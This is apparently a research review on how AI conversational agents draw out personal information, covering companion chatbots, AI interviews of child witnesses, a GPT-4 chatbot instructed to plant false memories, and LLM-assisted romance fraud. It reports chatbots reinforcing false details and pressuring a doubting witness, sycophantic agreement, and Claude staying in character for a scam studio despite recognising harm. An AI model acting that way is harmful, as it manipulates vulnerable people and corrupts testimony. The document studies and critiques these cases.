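There are two main explanations for why someone might confide in a machine. One is that it can't think badly of them. The other is that it comes to feel like a friend, so they tell it things for the same reasons they would tell a human friend. In terms of Omarzu's model of disclosure, the first lowers the risk of talking and the second raises the reward.

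The explanations lead to different predictions about whether people say more when they know the listener is a machine. An AI label should make people say more if they fear judgement, but less if they talk because of a bond, since most people don't expect a machine to care about them. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* supports the second prediction. People felt closer to an AI than to a human after exchanging personal answers, but only when the researchers had labelled the AI as human. The AI's answers also revealed more about its supposed self than the human partners' answers did, and people felt somewhat closer to partners who revealed more (a correlation of 0.24).

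An openly artificial interviewer may therefore gain disclosure by reducing fear but lose it by reducing trust. This would explain the study in which chatbots and humans drew equally intimate disclosures, although people felt less fear with the chatbots and more trust in the humans. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* describes a similar conflict in healthcare research, where distrust of the technology may outweigh the relief of not facing a person.

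Evidence that a machine can build a bond by talking about itself is mixed. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, one chatbot that did so encouraged people to share deeper thoughts over time, while another failed to create intimacy even when it made very personal disclosures.

The two explanations also differ on what should happen when a person learns that a human will read the transcript. If people open up to a machine only because it doesn't judge them, they should stop once they know a human will judge what they say. *Disclosure is not destigmatization* gives a reason to expect this. It argues that AI makes talking about mental illness less socially risky without reducing the stigma, so people may confide in a chatbot and still hide their distress from everyone else.

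But people may mainly fear the reaction of whoever is in front of them. Gratch and colleagues mention an older survey technique in which people sealed their written answers in an envelope, so that the interviewer in the room never saw them. They answered more honestly, even though they knew someone would open the envelope later. If so, a future reader makes little difference unless that reader has power over the person, as an employer or a police officer does.

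An emotional bond should survive the news better at first, because the supposed friend is still there and still kind. It might break later if the person decides that the friend has been passing on what they said in confidence. If they feel betrayed, they could end up revealing less than they would have to a human interviewer from the start.

The results of these experiments fit the idea that people react most to a live audience, but none of the experiments tested it directly by randomly telling some people, and not others, about a future reader. People were more guarded with the virtual interviewer when they thought someone was listening in. The soldiers reported more symptoms to it even though they knew the research team would have the recordings. The students who didn't feel watched by the voice bot were on a recorded video call with a researcher present. The job applicants covered more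 topics with an AI that had told them a recruiter would review everything, though they had little choice but to answer if they wanted the job.

Some people prefer machines for a reason that fits neither explanation well. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, adolescents who had talked to AI about difficult subjects said they didn't want to bother other people. Ranting at a bot needn't cause guilt, because nobody is there to find it annoying. This would probably still be true if a person read the transcript later, since they would have chosen to read it.

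### What people tell companion chatbots

A half-hour interview with a stranger's chatbot is a poor test of whether relationships form. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied people who already had such relationships. They surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters. Of these, 237 donated their chat histories, which contained 4,664 sessions averaging about 100 messages each.

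Only 11.8% of the users said companionship was their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Emotional distress came up in 61% of the conversations in which users disclosed a great deal about themselves, suicidal thoughts in 18% and substance use in 17.5%. One user recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a pretend parent.

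No experimenter could ask people to make such disclosures, and few participants would make them in a short, low-paid study. The donated chats also come from ordinary use, so most users were presumably not writing for researchers. Unlike the experiments, the chats can show how far disclosure to a chatbot can go.

The donated chats can't show that the chatbot caused people to disclose more. People with fewer close relationships disclosed slightly more, which might mean that they had bonded with the chatbot, or only that they had nobody else to tell. There is no record of what the same people would have told a patient human who was available at the same hour. Some of the confessions may also be fictional, because 68% of the donated sessions included romantic role-play and 31% included dark or illicit role-play, and a user may have been speaking as a character. About four fifths of the survey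 participants did not donate their chats, perhaps because of what was in them.

Among the survey's respondents who used chatbots mainly for companionship, those who disclosed more reported lower well-being. This pattern was not statistically significant when the researchers identified companionship users from their descriptions of the chatbot instead of their stated reason for using it. Disclosure may have made people feel worse, or unhappy people may have had more to disclose. Either way, the people who tell a companion chatbot the most may be the least able to cope with someone misusing it.

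### When more words mean more information

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compared the AI with. An AI interviewer gets more detail than a survey form that can't follow up or a recruiter who wants to finish the call. That gain comes from asking for detail, and a patient human could probably get it too, at much greater cost. When Guven and colleagues compared AI and human interviewers using the same guide and the same half hour, the AI's only clear advantage was in the amount of text.

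The interview topic also matters. Students have little reason to hide how they ask for help with coursework, and most people will readily explain their opinion of tariffs, so reducing fear of judgement can't add much to their answers. It can help more when the honest answer is embarrassing, as it was for the soldiers, but the experiments on embarrassing topics are older and used animated characters with scripted questions. A large trial in which current models and skilled human interviewers asked the same sensitive questions, with the answers checked against records, would be more informative than another comparison of word counts.

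Better models will probably close some of the gap in depth, since asking for an example is easy, and Zhang, Kim and colleagues treat their bot's habits as a snapshot of one version. The effect of better models on the fear of judgement is harder to predict, because people may start to feel that a machine could judge them if it seems to understand everything they say.

For someone who wants information that people would rather keep to themselves, these results mainly show what is easy to do with an AI. It can ask twice as many questions in the same time, and some of them will get the information. People also seem to find it easier to skip a machine's question or hang up on it. An open interviewer has to accept this, but a covert one has a reason to work around it.

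## AI questioning of witnesses and suspects

One wrong detail from a witness can send the police after the wrong person. To test how AI interviewers affect accuracy, researchers have shown films to children and adults, had an AI interview them, and compared their accounts with the film. Whether the AI helped or harmed memory depended largely on what it told the witness.

### Children questioned about a film

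In many child-abuse investigations, the child's account is the only evidence. Guidelines advise interviewers to use open prompts, which let children answer from memory in their own words, and to avoid yes-or-no questions, which encourage guessing. Even experienced interviewers ask fewer open questions than they should. A language model doesn't get tired or upset, so it might follow the guidelines more reliably.

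Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, tested ChatGPT against university students with no training in interviewing. The 78 children in the study, aged 6 to 8, each watched a film of up to 90 seconds in which a man and a child played together. The film included innocent acts that could be signs of abuse in another setting, such as taking photographs. Either ChatGPT or a student then questioned each child over a video call. In the ChatGPT group, an assistant typed in each answer and read the next question aloud, so every child heard a human voice. ChatGPT and the students had nearly identical instructions, which included always trying to use open questions.

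| Average per interview | ChatGPT | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.9 | 23.0 |
| Share of questions of a recommended type | 29% | 27% |
| Correct details, counting repeats | 14.9 | 23.0 |
| Different correct details | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Different correct details per question | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| False details | 2.05 | 3.45 |

ChatGPT asked fewer than half as many questions as the students but obtained about as many different correct details. It also obtained fewer false details, mainly because it asked fewer questions. False details made up about 12% of the details the children reported to ChatGPT and 13% of those they reported to the students. Elsewhere the paper gives lower averages for false details (1.73 for ChatGPT and 2.84 for the students), but the percentages calculated from these are also within a percentage point of each other.

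Sun and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT followed best practice competently, which seems generous. Of its 435 questions, 63% were closed and only one was fully open. The other questions of a recommended type were directive, such as asking what the people in the film had photographed. ChatGPT also tended to stop as soon as a child had given some information. Children in both groups reported only about a tenth of the details in the film, so a persistent interviewer could have asked about much more.

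ChatGPT's questions came after a pause of about nine seconds, compared with under four for the students. Sun and colleagues suggest that the extra time helped children remember. If so, some of ChatGPT's efficiency came from the delay while the assistant typed. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because children were assigned to ChatGPT when no student had booked the same time slot. The study used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

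### Rapport from a language model

Neither ChatGPT nor the students had instructions to build rapport. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) reports two further experiments, one on rapport and one on questions about the event.

In the rapport experiment, a language model or a human wrote the opening rapport-building questions, and every child then answered the same standard questions about what they had seen. Children talked more and gave more detailed answers when the model wrote the opening questions, and their later recall was more accurate. They liked both interviewers equally. Whether a person or an animated character asked the questions made no significant difference.

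The model's questions may have improved the children's testimony by giving them more practice at talking at length, rather than by building rapport. The children's ratings suggest this explanation, because if they liked both interviewers equally, the model probably didn't help them by seeming nicer. *Rapport-building in multiple interviews of children*, a study of 107 children questioned by human interviewers, found no significant difference in recall between those who had a separate rapport-building phase and those who didn't. It concluded that for events that weren't traumatic, a neutral chat beforehand may add nothing to a friendly interview. The 2026 experiment compared two sets of rapport questions with each other, so the model may have done better than an approach that adds little.

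In the other experiment, every child had the same rapport phase, and then either the model or a trained interviewer came up with the questions about the event. The model asked fewer questions than the interviewers, including fewer open ones. Each of its questions drew more correct details on average, but the children also made more errors about central details. Such errors are more serious than misremembering the colour of a chair, because a mistake about what the man did could change the outcome of a case. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* (2026), from a crime-prevention institute affiliated with the United Nations, concludes that AI should support trained interviewers and not replace them.

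A third study helps explain why a model that can write good questions may still interview poorly. In *Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing*, Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and 60 psychologists written interview excerpts and asked for the next question. GPT-4 wrote an open invitation 67.8% of the time, compared with 5.4% for the psychologists. But when GPT-4 conducted ten-minute interviews with simulated children, only about a third of its questions were of a recommended type, compared with nearly three quarters of professionals' questions.

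Software classified GPT-4's questions in the simulated interviews, while people classified the professionals' questions. People who rechecked a sample of the software's classifications agreed with 76.5% of them. Even if every disagreement had counted against GPT-4, correcting for them would have raised its share of recommended questions only to about 56%. Järvilehto and colleagues had told the model to ask short, open questions, so it apparently followed that instruction less as the conversation went on. A human interviewer who chooses among a model's suggestions could avoid some of this problem. Newer models may also follow the instructions for longer.

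### How a chatbot can fix an error in memory

In these experiments the AI was supposed to get an accurate account. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested what happens when a chatbot's questions contain false information. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery and randomly assigned 50 to each of four conditions:

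- Control: no questioning between the video and the memory test.
- Survey: 25 yes-or-no questions on a form, five of them misleading.
- Scripted chatbot: the same questions, one at a time, from what participants believed was a police chatbot.
- Generative chatbot: the same questions again, but GPT-4 also commented on each answer.

One misleading question asked about a security camera where the robbers had left their car, although they had arrived on foot. Everyone took a memory test soon afterwards, and nearly all took it again a week later. These are the average shares of the five planted details that people said they remembered:

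| Condition | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The 36.4% is a share of details, though the paper sometimes describes it as a share of users. The average person accepted 1.82 of the five. The scripted chatbot's results did not differ significantly from the survey's, so the chat format made little difference by itself, but adding GPT-4's comments did have an effect.

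Those comments could reinforce a false memory in several steps. A witness who answers the question about the camera has already accepted, perhaps without noticing, that there was a car. The chatbot then tells the witness that the answer is correct, mentions the car again and explains why it matters to the investigation. The car has now come up several times, and the witness thinks that someone with access to the evidence has confirmed it. Later the witness may remember the car but not where the idea came from, which psychologists call a source-monitoring error.

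The chatbot also challenged people who resisted a false detail. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it. The experiment can't separate the effects of praise, repetition and false authority, because the same comments often contained all three.

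False memories didn't fade over the week in the generative chatbot group and nearly doubled in the control group, so the gap shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. The first memory test may have planted some of the control group's errors, since it asked about details such as the tattoo.

Chan and colleagues also report that people were about twice as confident in their false memories after talking with the generative chatbot as people in the control group were (1.02 against 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 3). But any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.48 is possible only if people with no false memories were counted as zero. Part of the difference therefore reflects how many people had false memories rather than how confident they were in them.

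The researchers instructed the chatbot to reinforce the errors, and no human interviewer made the same comments for comparison. The experiment therefore can't show that AI is worse than a suggestive police officer, or how often an ordinary chatbot would reinforce errors. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes a later experiment in which some participants discussed an article with another deliberately misleading chatbot. They had more false memories and fewer accurate ones than participants in any other condition.

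Ordinary chatbots tend to agree with people, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. An AI interviewer with the same habit could turn a witness's guess into a firm memory without asking any misleading questions, although approving of what someone did is different from confirming what they saw. Milne and May, who study police interviewing, report that in their ongoing research, people recalled events less accurately after using AI that validated and elaborated on their accounts.

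### Chatbots that only collect an account

A chatbot that adds no information of its own can be useful to witnesses. Minhas, Elphick and Shaw (2021), in *Protecting victim and witness statement*, tested one built before ChatGPT existed. It followed parts of the cognitive interview, a method in which witnesses picture the scene and report everything, however trivial. The chatbot picked out key words from each answer and asked the witness to say more about them.

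After watching a short film of workplace harassment, 127 adults each reported what had happened using a chatbot, a simpler chatbot with fixed questions, a questionnaire, or one open request to describe everything. Those who used the first chatbot gave an average of 17.9 correct details, compared with 16.7 for the questionnaire, 15.8 for the simpler chatbot, and 14.2 for the open request. Only the difference from the open request was statistically significant. The first chatbot did better at drawing out extra description, with 4.1 correct items compared with about two for the questionnaire and the simpler chatbot. Its users made 1.5 mistakes on average, compared with 2.4 for those who used the questionnaire.

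Minhas and colleagues thought a real rapport phase wasn't possible with their chatbot, so it offered only a greeting and some ground rules. The company behind a commercial version funded the study, and one of the researchers had co-created that product.

Giving an early account can also protect a witness's memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam had 90 adults watch a staged event. Ten minutes later, a third of them answered brief questions from a chatbot, a third answered them in person and the rest gave no early account. A week later, all had a full interview with a human. Those who had used the chatbot recalled 51% of the details on the researchers' list, compared with 47% for those questioned in person and 34% for those who had given no early account. Both groups that gave early accounts were also slightly more accurate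 than the group that didn't. Only the human interviewer built rapport in the early interview, so the benefit apparently didn't depend on rapport.

Witnesses may ask a chatbot to go beyond this limited role. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second robbery video and wrote a statement with help from GPT. Some of those using the ordinary version asked it for details they might have missed, although it hadn't seen the video. They later judged the intruder more harshly than people whose version followed a standard protocol for interviewing witnesses. The study is small and had no group writing without AI, but it shows that witnesses can themselves ask for suggestions that could contaminate their statements.

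Police who use language models to process interviews may introduce errors even if a human asks all the questions. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists transcribing witness interviews and translating them into English among the tasks for language models. A mistranslated verb could change a witness's account after the interview, and the witness might then read the altered version and accept it.

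### No trial with suspects

No published trial appears to have tested a language model questioning real or mock suspects. The closest experiment is a student thesis that used a robot without a language model.

*The guilt machine* (Kambel, 2022) adapted a 2003 experiment by Kassin and colleagues, using a robot as the interviewer. In the original experiment, people who expected a suspect to be guilty asked more accusing questions, suspects became defensive, and outside listeners thought the suspects seemed guiltier. In Kambel's version, 20 participants, mostly students, imagined that they had either stolen a laptop or only visited the building. A robot introduced as a detective asked them scripted questions that presumed either guilt or innocence. A researcher controlled the robot from behind a screen.

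Participants said they were friendlier to the robot when it presumed innocence. But the rules forbade them to confess, so the experiment can't show how a robot affects confessions. Other listeners also couldn't reliably tell which questions presumed guilt. Kambel then chose the eight recordings that best fitted their conditions and played one to each of about 200 people. These listeners rated suspects as more defensive with the accusing robot, but no more likely to be guilty. Even the finding about defensiveness is hard to rely on, because Kambel chose the recordings partly by how the suspects came across.

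Other automated interviewers have screened people without accusing them of anything. BORDERS, a research centre at the University of Arizona, tried a kiosk that assessed travellers' truthfulness at a border programme's enrolment centre. In a 2014 study described in Gizmodo's *Job Applicants Admit More to a Computer Avatar*, an animated face asked 120 US Army trainees scripted questions in a mock security-clearance interview. Vice's *Oh Great, Robots Are Set to Conduct National Security Clearance Interviews* reports that the trainees admitted more alcohol use and mental-health problems to the face than on a questionnaire, but about as much drug use and as many criminal charges. The face may have made people more willing to discuss embarrassing subjects, but not to admit things with legal consequences.

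Researchers could run the missing trial using the laboratory cheating design, with a model in place of the human interviewer. In the earlier worked example, 10% of innocent people confessed under direct questioning and 25% under accusatorial questioning. A trial would need about 100 innocent participants per approach to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

### What research on human interviewers suggests

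In laboratory studies, accusatorial questioning by humans roughly triples the odds of a false confession compared with direct questioning. Many of the tactics are verbal, so a police force could instruct a chatbot to use them. If the words themselves lead to false confessions, at least some of the risk should apply to AI questioning too.

How much of what is known about police questioning carries over to AI probably depends on why the person confesses. Balko, in *Why would ChatGPT "confess" to a crime it didn't commit?*, distinguishes compliant false confessions from internalised ones. In a compliant confession, suspects know they are innocent but want the questioning to end. If police falsely claim to have found their DNA, suspects may assume that someone has made a mistake and that the courts will correct it. In over half of the exonerations involving a false confession, the questioning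 had lasted more than 12 hours. A chatbot on a suspect's own phone couldn't create that pressure, because the suspect could close it. A chatbot in a police station could, and it could keep asking questions without a break.

In an internalised confession, suspects come to believe that they committed the crime. Chan and colleagues' results suggest this may be possible with AI, since the chatbot's comments changed what people remembered. But misremembering a stranger's tattoo is a much smaller error than falsely remembering that one committed a crime. Their participants also had nothing to lose by accepting a false detail, whereas a suspect has a strong reason to resist.

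A false confession can also sound well informed. In a mock-crime experiment with 59 students, Alceste, Jones and Kassin (2020) found that interviewers gave away facts about the crime to both innocent and guilty suspects, and that false confessions later contained accurate details. A model with the whole case file could leak facts in the same way. Police could guard against this by withholding certain facts from the model. If a suspect then supplied one of them, it couldn't have come from the model's questions.

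In research on human interviewers, the information-gathering approach, which uses open questions, has drawn out more true confessions than direct questioning. A model that took this approach might do the same, but in simulated interviews with children, GPT-4 didn't keep asking open questions for even ten minutes.

### Where the inference fails

Legal stakes could change the comparison between a human and an AI interviewer. People in the earlier studies felt less judged by a machine, but a suspect may worry more about prison than about being judged. Suspects might be more guarded with an AI if they expect software to keep and search every word, or less guarded because typing to a chatbot doesn't feel like a police interview. No experiment so far can distinguish between these possibilities.

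An officer sitting beside the screen might bring back the pressure that a machine was supposed to remove, but without one, nobody may notice that a suspect is ill, confused or close to collapse. Minhas and colleagues raise a similar concern about their chatbot for witnesses, which couldn't recognise a crisis and get help. Sun and colleagues' experiment provides little evidence about leaving anyone alone with an AI, because an adult read out every question and parents could watch and stop the interview.

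The people at most risk are largely missing from the research. The children in Sun and colleagues' study were cooperative and had watched something harmless, and most of the adult experiments recruited students or online participants. Milne and May call AI's effects on vulnerable witnesses, including trauma survivors and people with cognitive disabilities, an urgent unknown. The same gap exists for vulnerable suspects. Average results from healthy volunteers could miss a serious risk to, for example, a frightened teenager who agrees with whatever an adult suggests.

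Finally, language models tend to agree with people, and human interviewers don't have quite the same tendency. Agreement might protect a suspect who firmly denies the crime, because the model may accept the denial. But it could harm a suspect who begins to wonder aloud whether they did it, if the model treats the doubt as progress toward a confession. The model may also agree with the police. If its instructions describe the suspect as guilty, it might question the suspect accordingly, much as the interviewers did in Kassin and colleagues' study.

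One informal test put a model in the suspect's place. A man named Heaton told The Intercept (2026) that he had accused ChatGPT of hacking his email, which it could not have done, and had claimed that an OpenAI employee confirmed it. He eventually found wording for a written confession that ChatGPT would endorse. This is a reason not to let a model negotiate the wording of a suspect's statement, since it may settle on a false version that is acceptable to everyone. The test can't explain why people confess, because ChatGPT can't be imprisoned.

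## Romance fraud: interviews with insiders and a week-long trial

Romance fraudsters talk to the same person for weeks and then take their savings, whereas people in most of the chatbot trials described earlier had one short conversation and little to lose. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a supposed friend or lover steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. It is also known as "pig butchering", a name the researchers avoid because it dehumanises victims. The researchers interviewed insiders, then ran a trial to find out whether an AI could win as much trust as a person.

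### Inside the compounds

Much of this fraud comes from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force people to work. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them as victims of trafficking, and 30 had held more senior roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field. For safety, they made no recordings and instead took notes during and just after each conversation.

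The fraud has three stages. In the first, workers contact large numbers of strangers and decide who is worth pursuing. In the second, they message the chosen targets every day for weeks or months to build trust, and gradually bring up investing. In the third, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to put money into a fake trading platform. Victims can often withdraw small gains at first, but when they try to take out more, the scammers invent fees and freeze their accounts. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

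Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors sketched and staffing data that its personnel staff confirmed. They found that 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The other 13% ran the operation, carried out the final theft, laundered the money and looked after the technology. The conversations take so many people because workers have to approach many strangers to find one good target, then write to that person for weeks. The final stage is short, and managers keep it for their most skilled staff because a mistake there would waste all the earlier work. Recruits with no experience can do the rest with scripts and standard training.

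The paper's abstract applies the 87% to "scam labor" in general, which is a broad claim to base on one division when the researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites. The split of work behind the figure is better supported, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers between stages.

The first stage depends most on drawing out information. A Malaysian survivor said workers had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then pursued people who had money and seemed lonely, responsive and trusting, and dropped those who had little to invest, rarely replied or kept raising doubts.

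These facts are enough for a romance fraudster to choose a victim. Nearly all of them come up in small talk, and they overlap heavily with what people told chatbots most readily in Zhan and colleagues' trial.

One of the five victims turned down the fraudster's investment offers for a long time and told him they were risky. The fraudster praised this caution and apologised for causing any discomfort, and the victim was eventually drawn in. Participants in CREST's study of online chats had expected an apology to work best.

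### What the insiders said about AI

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in that period said they used ChatGPT daily, and 30 mentioned reaching it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Their managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. They mainly used ChatGPT to translate messages, adjust the tone and draft replies. One worker spoke no English and relied on it to write to English speakers.

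The result of 34 out of 34 is striking, but the interviewees were people whom charities and field contacts could reach, and some may have worked in the same compounds. The interviews show that AI was routine in the places these people knew, but they can't establish a rate for the whole industry.

More automated uses, such as having a model generate opening messages or answer several targets at once, were less common, and under 35% of insiders reported them. Nobody reported full automation of the trust-building stage. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. At that point, AI mostly removed the language barrier for workers, who still carried on the conversations themselves. Gressel and colleagues expected full automation to follow as models became cheaper and police raids made compounds harder to run.

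### A week with two partners

The researchers then tested the trust-building stage on volunteers from a university community and its networks. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would chat with two people. In fact, one partner was a university staff member and the other was an AI that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model from early 2025.

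Participants texted each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days. The conversations were friendly but not romantic, and both partners followed a broad plan based on fraudsters' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Participants then rated both partners on several trust scales before learning that one had been an AI. Thirty-two people started the trial and 22 finished it (14 women and eight men, from 12 countries).

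The AI scored higher on every scale. The p-values below give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if participants really trusted both partners equally.

| Scale | p-value |
|---|---|
| Emotional trust | 0.004 |
| Felt connection | 0.020 |
| Reliability | 0.076 |
| Trust in online conversation | 0.085 |
| Overall trust (an average of the scales) | 0.007 |

Testing four scales makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. After a standard correction for this (Holm's method), only the result for emotional trust remains significant at the 0.05 level. That scale is relevant to elicitation because it covers whether participants could talk freely to the partner and confide in them. However, the question about feeling comfortable sharing personal details belongs to the scale for trust in online conversation, where the difference was not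 significant.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages. That is between 2.3 and four times as many as the human partner received, though Gressel and colleagues describe it as nearly twice as many. One participant called the AI a very good listener, and another found its company "almost addictive". This fits the earlier experiment on closeness to an AI labelled as human.

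The disguise may have worked less well than the paper suggests. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI and asked which, 20 of the 22 participants chose correctly. If they had all been guessing, the chance of 20 or more being right would have been about 1 in 16,500. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight bias. Hindsight can make people exaggerate their earlier suspicions, but it doesn't explain how they identified the right partner, so the conversations must have contained clues. Some participants had doubts during the week, but the AI's excuses satisfied nearly all of them, so people may notice the signs and still need a reason to take them seriously.

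### How strong the compliance result is

The result that attracted most attention is that 46% of participants installed the AI's app and 18% installed the human's. With 22 participants, that is about ten people against four. (Ten out of 22 is 45.5%, which the paper seems to have rounded up.)

Every participant received both requests, so the right test is a paired one. A person who installed both apps, or neither, provides no information about which partner was more persuasive. Only those who complied with one partner and refused the other count. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of those people would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With *n* such people, of whom *k* favoured the less successful partner, the exact form of McNemar's test gives

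p = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *k*)] / 2ⁿ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. Totals of ten and four fit five different patterns:

| Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | Both | Neither | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0.109 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.146 |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.180 |

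The difference is significant at the 0.05 level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. Gressel and colleagues call the AI's compliance rate "significantly higher", but they report no test, p-value or count of people who complied with both the human and the AI. The abstract of the paper they published at a security conference in August 2026 still gave a p-value for trust but none for compliance.

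The first two rows are perhaps the most likely, because some people will install almost anything a friendly person suggests. If the two decisions were unrelated, about two people would have installed both apps, which gives a p-value of about 0.11. The AI probably did better in this sample, but the evidence that it would do so again is weaker than the paper implies. The researchers could settle which row is right by reporting how many people installed both apps.

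Besides chance, another problem is that the human partner recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its invented character had supposedly helped to improve. Saying yes to the AI therefore meant doing a friend a favour, and some people may have had more use for a productivity app.

The human partners were also a weak stand-in for criminals. They had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal jobs, whereas workers in compounds have months of practice and face violence if they miss their targets. The researchers accept that real fraudsters would probably do better. But someone handling a hundred chats in a shift has much less time for each than these partners presumably had. The paper doesn't give the number of human partners, and if there were only a few, one dull partner could have lowered the human scores considerably. The AI may have won mainly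 by always being available and interested, which would still be useful to a fraudster.

Ten of the 32 people who started dropped out, for lack of time or interest according to the researchers. If all ten would have refused both requests, the compliance rates would fall to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human, but the p-value would not change, because the test excludes people who refuse both. The p-value would change if the AI had put some of them off. Even if six participants installed only the AI's app and none installed only the human's, the pattern most favourable to the AI, adding two dropouts who would have installed only the human's app would raise the p-value from 0.03 to 0.29.

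In *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, Gaetano (2026) told accountants that bots had got people to install a "sketchy app". The app was harmless, and none of the humans were scammers. Both partners, bot and human, had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a good reason to think the app was safe or that trying it was part of the study.

### Why installing an app differs from giving up a secret

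The app request tested persuasion. The participant knew exactly what the partner wanted, could refuse without awkward consequences and could delete the app a minute later. By contrast, someone who reveals a secret can't take it back, and may never have noticed a chance to refuse.

Willingness to do one thing for a partner also doesn't imply willingness to do another, just as the informants in Neequaye and colleagues' experiment weighed each fact separately. Someone might install a friend's app to be nice and still refuse to talk about their employer's plans. A cautious person who never installs unknown software might happily spend an evening telling a sympathetic listener about a divorce.

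The trial gave nobody a secret to protect, and the researchers did not report how much participants revealed about themselves over the week. They logged every message, so they could have counted the personal facts each partner obtained, as Zhan and colleagues did. That count would have been a better measure of elicitation than the app, but it would still need to be adjusted for the number of messages, since someone who writes three times as much to one partner will probably reveal more to that partner even if they trust both equally.

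It is also unclear whether trust led to the installations. Participants rated their partners after the requests, so doing the favour may have raised their ratings. Gressel and colleagues don't report whether the people who trusted a partner most were the ones who installed its app.

The trial left out the first stage of the fraud. Participants had agreed to chat every day, whereas most real targets presumably ignore the first message. The trial therefore can't show whether an AI is good at finding people who will talk, or at learning the facts about them that fraudsters use to choose victims.

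### Automation in 2026

In more recent cases, AI has done more of the talking. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore and chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift, using software built on American AI models. He was doing the same work that Gressel and colleagues' insiders described, but faster. Records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month. That is roughly 1,700 a day, far more than he could have talked to, so most of them probably received little more than an opening message.

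*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a scam in which a chatbot handled the first contact with victims. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned accounts that very likely belonged to a group in Cambodia running a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Advertisements led the men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The conversation then moved to the messaging app Telegram, where automated messages and human workers using ChatGPT continued it. Other staff eventually demanded a series of increasingly large payments.

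OpenAI estimates that the group was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. It relied mainly on what the fraudsters had typed into ChatGPT, and could not check their claims about targets and income. OpenAI also thinks the targeted advertisements did much to bring people in, so the chatbot's charm doesn't fully explain the group's success.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest known case, a network of fake dating apps. 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a fuller account. A studio used Anthropic's model Claude to build and run more than 20 apps that promised real people, although about three quarters of the profiles that users saw were AI characters. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 characters chatted with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. According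 to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026), the studio hired real people mainly for video calls. Software offered these workers three possible replies to each message.

This goes well beyond what the insiders had described a year or so earlier. But the studio made money by charging users to keep chatting, so it had to keep them interested but never had to persuade them to make a large investment. The case shows that one operator could automate friendly conversation on a huge scale, but not that AI can run an investment fraud from start to finish.

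In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, users also told the characters that they were seriously ill or in extreme distress. 凤凰网 reports that Claude recognised the possible harm in its internal reasoning but stayed in character and kept chatting. This gave the studio, which only wanted to sell chat credits, intimate information that a blackmailer could use.

Nobody knows how much money the apps' users lost. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that losses to romance scams rose 38% in the previous year, with older Americans losing over $500 million. Those figures don't separate frauds that used AI from the rest, so they can't show how much of the rise AI caused.

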